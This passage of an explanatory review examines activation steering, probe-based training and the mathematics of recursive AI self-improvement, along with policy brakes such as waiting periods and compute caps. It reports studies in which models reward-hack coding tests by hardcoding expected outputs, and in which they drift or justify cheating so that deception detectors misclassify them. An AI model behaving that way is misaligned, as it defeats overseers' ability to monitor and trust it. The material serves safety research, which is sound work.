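A sensor may also need a different setpoint in different conditions. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the assistant axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two independent English versions scored 0.97. Compared with English, Spanish scored 0.91 and Swahili 0.38.

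In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state was below the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set for English, so their cap would keep correcting a model that was behaving normally, most strongly in languages with little text on the web. The axis transferred better than the threshold. In nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant cut harmful answers to a jailbreak from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own.

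### Does the correction push the right way?

Millidge's minimum requirement for control is a dial that turns the system in the intended direction. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested steering vectors for 67 behaviours in three models. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and the rest did not meet Millidge's requirement.

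Steering one behaviour with a vector that worked also significantly affected 22 to 33 others on average, usually by a quarter of a point or less on a four-point scale. Some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite directions. In one model, making answers more thorough also made the model disclose more uncertainty, but making it disclose more uncertainty made its answers less thorough.

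Side effects matter more when several controllers work at once. Suppose that one controller lowers trait A and another lowers trait B, each with strength k, and that every unit of correction to one trait raises the other by c units. If both traits are too high by the same amount x, then

x' = −k(1 − c)x.

With c = 0.5, the corrections work at half speed. With c above 1, both traits run away, even though each controller would work well alone. Increasing k only makes them run away faster.

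Developers can anticipate some of the side effects. Ong and colleagues predicted, without steering the model, whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were right in 68% to 78% of cases. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) finds and removes the component of a steering vector that weakens safety, but this requires knowing in advance which side effect to measure.

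Tang and colleagues found side effects that standard tests of general knowledge and coherence missed. In their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on hallucinations had also weakened refusals, so that 72% of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded. Preventative steering against hallucination cut this to 4%, a much larger change than it made to hallucination itself. However, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of the same attacks on a Llama model from 8% to 12%.

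Large corrections are less predictable than small ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a strong push can move activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, which makes the output incoherent. In Tang and colleagues' hallucination experiment with Llama, the attack success rate fell to 14.5% as they increased the strength to 2.25, then rose to 22% at a strength of 3. These are single runs, so the rise may be noise. If it is real, a controller that keeps strengthening its correction until the attacks stop would go past the best setting and let more attacks succeed.

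### What happens when training pushes against the sensor?

Capping limits activations while a model runs, so the weights can't adapt to it. Training against an internal sensor is riskier, because it may change the sensor's reading instead of the model's behaviour.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that the outcome depends on how the sensor is used in training. Their sensors were probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations, and the model had 1 billion parameters. They measured a probe's accuracy as the chance that it scores a toxic answer above a harmless one, which would be 50% if the probe were guessing.

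In one method, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one the probe rated least toxic over the one it rated most toxic. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 98%. Choosing the answers with a text classifier reduced toxic answers further, to 11%, but made the model harder to monitor. Probes not used in that training were 87% accurate, and even newly trained ones reached only 77%.

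In the other method, Wehner and Fritz trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's reading to the loss, so gradient descent could lower the reading directly. The penalty had little effect on behaviour, with 35% of answers toxic compared with 38% without it. The probe also became slightly less accurate, although retraining it recovered most of the lost accuracy. All these results come from one run per method. Retraining a probe requires fresh, correctly labelled examples. A text classifier can label toxicity, but nobody has an equally easy way to label deception.

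In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. They protected their sensor, the probes that supplied the reward, by attaching it to a frozen copy of the model. The probes measured the frozen copy's activations as it processed each correction, so the model in training could raise its reward only by writing something different.

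The complete system, which also chose the best of 32 attempted corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Inserting the corrections into the text accounted for most of the rest, partly because the model hallucinated less in the text that followed them. Scores on standard tests changed little, and the reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. But the monitor that selected claims for checking caught only 56% of hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues trained for just 360 steps, and accept that longer training might teach a model to evade the probes.

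A frozen copy protects against changes in the activations but not against misleading text. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. The activations drifted until a deception detector no longer worked properly, even when training didn't penalise the models for setting it off. Adding a penalty taught some models to justify the cheating in their answers, and the detector then classified them as honest. A large enough detector penalty combined with a strong KL penalty could keep the models honest.

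## Can damping stop a runaway in AI research itself?

The corrections for drift act on one model at a time. But AI systems also help build the models that replace them, and this loop can speed up even if every model in it behaves well. For example, Millidge's plan to correct an AI after each round of self-modification doesn't limit how quickly the rounds follow one another.

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine "could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

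People still do part of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote their own code when they built the first Claude, and chatbots began supplying short pieces of it in 2023. AI systems have since taken on larger tasks, including running experiments to improve other AI systems. Ord counts all of this as recursive self-improvement (RSI), whether people do almost all of the work or none of it.

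### Faster than exponential, but finite

Let A be the capability of the best AI system, and suppose that it alone sets the speed of progress, so that A' = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and climbing from a starting level A₀ to infinity takes

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, capability reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, since something outside the equation would stop the growth first.

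Most recent models of RSI borrow a formula from economics, f(A) = A^r. The integral then converges whenever r is above 1, so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. With f(A) = A·ln A, growth is faster than exponential, but the integral diverges. The table starts each process at 10:

| Time | A' = A | A' = A·ln A | A' = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
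| 0.09 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 27 | 523 | infinite since 0.1 |
| 2 | 74 | 24 million | – |
| 3 | 201 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | – |

The middle formula could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because they benefit a little from each other's work. Ord accepts that few formulas fall between exponential growth and a singularity, but this changes once the model includes the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

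### The time one trip takes

The equation A' = f(A) assumes that every improvement helps at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. If each round adds A² to the capability, then

A(n + 1) = A(n) + A(n)².

Starting from 1, this gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the first five rounds. The continuous version, A' = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time, but the version with separate rounds stays finite after any number of rounds because each round adds a finite amount.

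Infinity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord calls the duration of a round the generation time, T, and proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough.
- Capability grows without limit from round to round.

The second condition is easy to meet, since adding 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on is enough. The first condition is much harder to meet. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 in which AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster machines finish the next in one year and the one after in six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the doublings take 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 years and so on, a hundred of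 them take about 10 years, a thousand take about 15, and the total grows without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

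Progress can be fast even without a singularity. If Solomonoff's doublings can't take less than a month, computer speeds would still double every month after the first four years, which is about a 4,000-fold increase each year. Ord stresses that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year.

### When improvements compound

Ord's conditions concern the long run. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks whether a small improvement today leads to larger ones later or fades.

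Suppose that a laboratory gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise be. Its better AI makes research more productive after a delay τ, the time a gain needs to pass through training and testing into a new model. On the other hand, the laboratory has used up some of the easier discoveries, so further progress is harder. Burtsev compares the two effects with a reproduction number:

R = realised gain/σ.

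The realised gain is how much a unit of capability raises research productivity, counting only the share that survives testing, training and release. σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If v is the speed of progress, the lead x follows

x'(t) = vσ·(R·x(t − τ) − x(t)).

R is the loop gain of this process. The lead grows when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1. At R = 1, any constant lead satisfies the equation, whatever the delay. Delay can make a stable system unstable in a correcting loop, but it does not change the threshold in this amplifying loop.

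Delay does limit how fast a lead can grow. Trying x = e^(λt) gives

λ + vσ = vσR·e^(−λτ).

As research gets faster, λ approaches (ln R)/τ. At that limit, each trip multiplies the lead by R, and no amount of money or computing power can make the trip shorter than τ. More research effort raises v but doesn't change R in this model, so the speed of progress doesn't prove whether R is above or below 1.

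R itself changes over time. In Burtsev's main scenarios, a given research approach has a ceiling, which he sets at 1, and σ rises from 2 at today's level of zero to 10 at a capability of 0.8. Companies also get better at using AI's contributions, so R first rises and then falls. He lets 0.5 stand for artificial general intelligence, roughly human ability across many tasks, and 0.8 for superintelligence:

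| Gain before losses | Highest R | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row R never comes near 1, but the feedback still shortens the time to reach 0.8 by 22 years. In the last three rows R passes 1 and later falls back below it as the remaining discoveries get harder. This increasing difficulty is negative feedback that nobody designed, and it stops the runaway. In the last row, however, it does so only after capability has passed both thresholds within six months.

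The table shows how much the results depend on the gain, the share that survives development and the rate at which research gets harder. Nobody has measured these directly, so nobody can calculate R for a real company. The years are not forecasts, because Burtsev matched the first row to surveys in which experts put human-level AI at around 2050 and chose half a year as a plausible delay.

### Laboratories that amplify one another

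Companies also learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 on their own, so a lead in either would fade, but a lead in one also produces a lead 0.4 times as large in the other. If both have a lead of 1, each gets 0.8 from its own loop and 0.4 from the other laboratory. Their combined R is therefore 1.2, so improvements compound, although neither laboratory could sustain this alone.

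Burtsev compares several such networks. Three laboratories that share a lot go from general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three that share little take 6.1 years, even though he gives the open group less research effort. The parameters are again illustrative, but the arithmetic implies that a regulator who examined each company separately could find every one below the threshold and miss a runaway in the industry as a whole.

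### Controls on power and data

Data centre operators can already slow AI development by capping electrical power, holding back computing jobs, limiting incoming data or stopping training until a model passes an evaluation. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) describes these as controls with provable guarantees against runaway growth.

The paper's main safety theorem uses the same integral as Ord's. If some permitted policy keeps the growth of capability I below a function a(I), and the integral of 1/a diverges, then capability can't reach infinity in finite time. The theorem is true, but it assumes that such a policy exists. Finding one is the difficult part, and the paper omits its controller designs "for brevity".

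The guarantee also allows very fast growth. Exponential growth satisfies the condition at any speed, so capability could double every week. A growth rate of A·ln A also satisfies it, and that rate took A from 10 to 24 million in two units of time.

A cap on power doesn't guarantee even this much by itself. Jafari and colleagues limit the growth of capability, I, to Φ(I)·φ, where φ depends on power, memory and data connections, and Φ describes how much a more capable system gets out of the same hardware. The cap limits only φ. If Φ(I) = I², capability still reaches infinity at constant power. To rule that out, an operator has to know how Φ behaves. Power meters are fast and accurate, but they can't detect progress in algorithms, which can raise capability without changing the power reading.

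The paper therefore adds benchmark scores and tests whether progress speeds up more than in proportion to capability. If it doesn't, the paper counts this towards a certificate of safety. Ord explains that such a test can't be conclusive without strong assumptions about f, because the integral runs to infinity and slow growth over the measured range can be followed by fast growth beyond it, or the reverse.

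The paper's analysis of the dangerous case also contains a mistake in its upper limit on the time to a singularity for systems that start below the level where growth becomes self-amplifying. With I' = I², a starting level of 1 and a threshold of 2, the formula gives a negative time, −0.5. The mistake doesn't affect the safety theorem, but it makes the formula unsuitable for setting a deadline.

### Waiting before a new model joins in

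A waiting period directly lengthens the generation time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a possible law with five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

According to passages quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

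In Burtsev's model, a wait adds to τ. Nobody has measured R, but with illustrative values of R = 1.5 and τ = half a year, a lead doubles every 10.3 months if research is fast enough for the limit (ln R)/τ to apply. A 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 11.0 months, and a 75-day wait, the middle of the proposed range, lengthens it to 14.5 months.

Away from that limit, a wait makes less difference. The table gives the doubling time in months for three values of vσ, the rate at which a lead would fade without feedback. The lowest is the value at the start of Burtsev's scenario with a gain of 6, where R is also 1.5. The last column halves the speed of research instead of adding a wait, as a limit on computing power might:

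| vσ per year | No measure | 14-day wait | 75-day wait | Research speed halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 212 | 213 | 217 | 412 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 23.9 | 28.2 |
| very large | 10.3 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 |

Adding a wait to the feedback loop helps when research is very fast, because growth is then limited by the time each trip round the loop takes. Halving the speed of research doesn't help in that case. When research is slow, a lead grows slowly because there is little progress to build on, and a wait hardly matters.

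This fits the advice of elifland and romeo (2026) in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, which compares waits with a cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. They rate the cap as similar to waits or slightly better, but would ideally combine the cap's immediate slowdown with the wait's lasting effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

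The effect of limiting computing power depends on how much progress comes from software alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. But its model excludes a runaway driven by software alone, which is the case that worries people most.

Neither measure in the table brings R below 1, so they slow the runaway, like friction on the hilltop, but don't reverse it. A wait that applies to every generation also rules out a singularity, because the generation time can't shrink to zero and Ord's first condition therefore fails.

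The minimum is low, though. If everything else in the loop became instantaneous, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, and if each doubled capability, the total increase would be 67-million-fold. A 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations, or about a 29-fold increase. A fixed wait slows the loop by a larger proportion as the rest of the loop gets shorter. Fourteen days adds 8% to a six-month loop and 46% to a one-month loop.

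A more detailed forecast also finds modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It generously assumes that a wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The median delays are:

| Wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
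|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The ranges around these medians are wide. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks. The estimated effect under the same model is only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continued, so the delay affected only part of the loop.

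The wait also lets evaluators examine a model before it influences its successor, a benefit that comparing doubling times leaves out. The proposal restricts only the model's use in research on more capable AI, so customers can use it during the wait and may reveal faults that tests missed, as GPT-4o users did within three days.

Slower growth also gives regulators longer to respond. Under the aviation margin, which allows a delay of 0.16/a, a correction should take effect within 2.4 months if the process doubles every 10.3 months, and within 3.3 months if it doubles every 14.5 months. The extra time helps only if evaluators find what is wrong and someone can act on it. Amodei's other principles provide for this with mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a government power to block dangerous models.

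A fixed wait becomes feedback control if the agency lengthens it in response to what evaluators find, because its length then depends on a measurement. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable brakes, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate, over a complete pause, because nobody knows in advance when slowing down will be most valuable. Adjusting a brake requires a reliable measurement of how fast AI research is going.

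### What can an agency measure?

A rising growth rate is the most obvious warning sign, but it does not always lead to a singularity. Suppose a measure of capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the formula f(A) = A^r, this would mean that a singularity is coming. Ord points out that if the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in the first year but never become infinite.

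A steady growth rate isn't reassuring either. If research is getting harder, progress would slow without AI, so AI can contribute a lot while the pace stays the same.

Estimating R requires measuring how much each gain in AI ability raises the productivity of the next round of research. Benchmarks of AI agents don't measure this. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can get better at their tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. A company may just be applying the same method of improvement repeatedly.

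Even a direct estimate of R might not settle the matter. Ord warns that feedback loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near such thresholds, while measurements of AI capability are rough. If an agency estimated R at 1 with a possible error of 10%, a laboratory's lead could be either fading or growing.

The same progress can also look linear or exponential depending on the scale, as Ord warns using the example of chess programs. They have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating. Because Elo is logarithmic, the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Ord adds that the length of tasks an AI can complete, a widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR, could in principle go to infinity just because the AI stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

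The proposed waiting period applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it depends on a measure of capability. Researchers disagree on what it should cover. Many test how many kinds of task a system can do, but Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. If a new model learned much faster than the last but scored about the same on existing tests, its developer could argue that the wait didn't apply.

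Computing power is easier to measure. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use it and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company shifts away from research, so the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share it uses to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Such audits would show whether a company stays within a cap, but, like power meters, they can't detect better algorithms.

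Ord suggests that governments require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Dates are easier to audit than capability. On their own they don't show how much each generation adds, but governments could use them to tell whether the loop is getting shorter, which is the decisive question for a singularity under his theorem.

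### Does the loop brake itself?

Some researchers expect AI self-improvement to slow down without any intervention. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three conditions for a runaway: the loop is closed, each model brings bigger improvements than the last, and the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, accepts that AI will be central to building new models but thinks friction will keep all three conditions from being met. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

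His main reason is that AI agents are good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's loss on a test set, whereas the best human researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals. In the later stages of training, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other tasks. Using more agents also leads to more repeated work.

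Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that further progress gets harder as scientists learn more about intelligence. In Burtsev's terms, the friction lowers the share of AI's contributions that survive development, and the complexity brake raises σ. Both reduce R and, unlike a waiting period, could bring it below 1.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. This doesn't refute Lambert, who predicted in March that there would be a year or more of rapid progress. Burtsev's scenarios also include such a brake, but in some of them it takes effect only after superintelligence. Whether the brake would act in time depends on how quickly research gets harder, which nobody has measured.

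### One laboratory among several

A proposal from a leading company also raises doubts about the company's motives. In the September essay, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which rules benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. The charge has some basis, because large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would apply only to models well ahead of earlier ones, so it would burden the leaders most. How far the law favours large companies would depend on details such as who decides what counts as "significantly greater capabilities".

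Häggström makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is doing too little. He calculates that if AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay it by at most 84 days. He criticises the company for supporting a longer wait in law while refusing to adopt one unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

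Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argues that a leading company has more influence on how carefully others work. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also causes others to race by racing to superintelligence itself.

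How much one company can achieve alone depends on how many others remain. Suppose two laboratories each get 0.8 from their own loop and 0.4 from the other's, so that R is 1.2. If one stops research altogether, R falls to 0.8 and the runaway ends. With four laboratories that each get 0.8 from their own loop and 0.4 from the other three combined, R is also 1.2. If one stops, each of the others loses only a third of what it received from its rivals, so R is still 1.07 and the runaway continues. A company that only waits 14 days achieves less than one that stops, because it delays its own effects without reducing any.

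The same problem arises between countries. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.

Others think that the United States could safely slow down first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable algorithms to steal. In the example's terms, Chinese laboratories' progress comes partly from the cross-effects, which shrink when American progress slows. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the main American advantage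 is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. A waiting period wouldn't reduce that advantage, though Parrack also considers what would happen if controls on chip exports failed.
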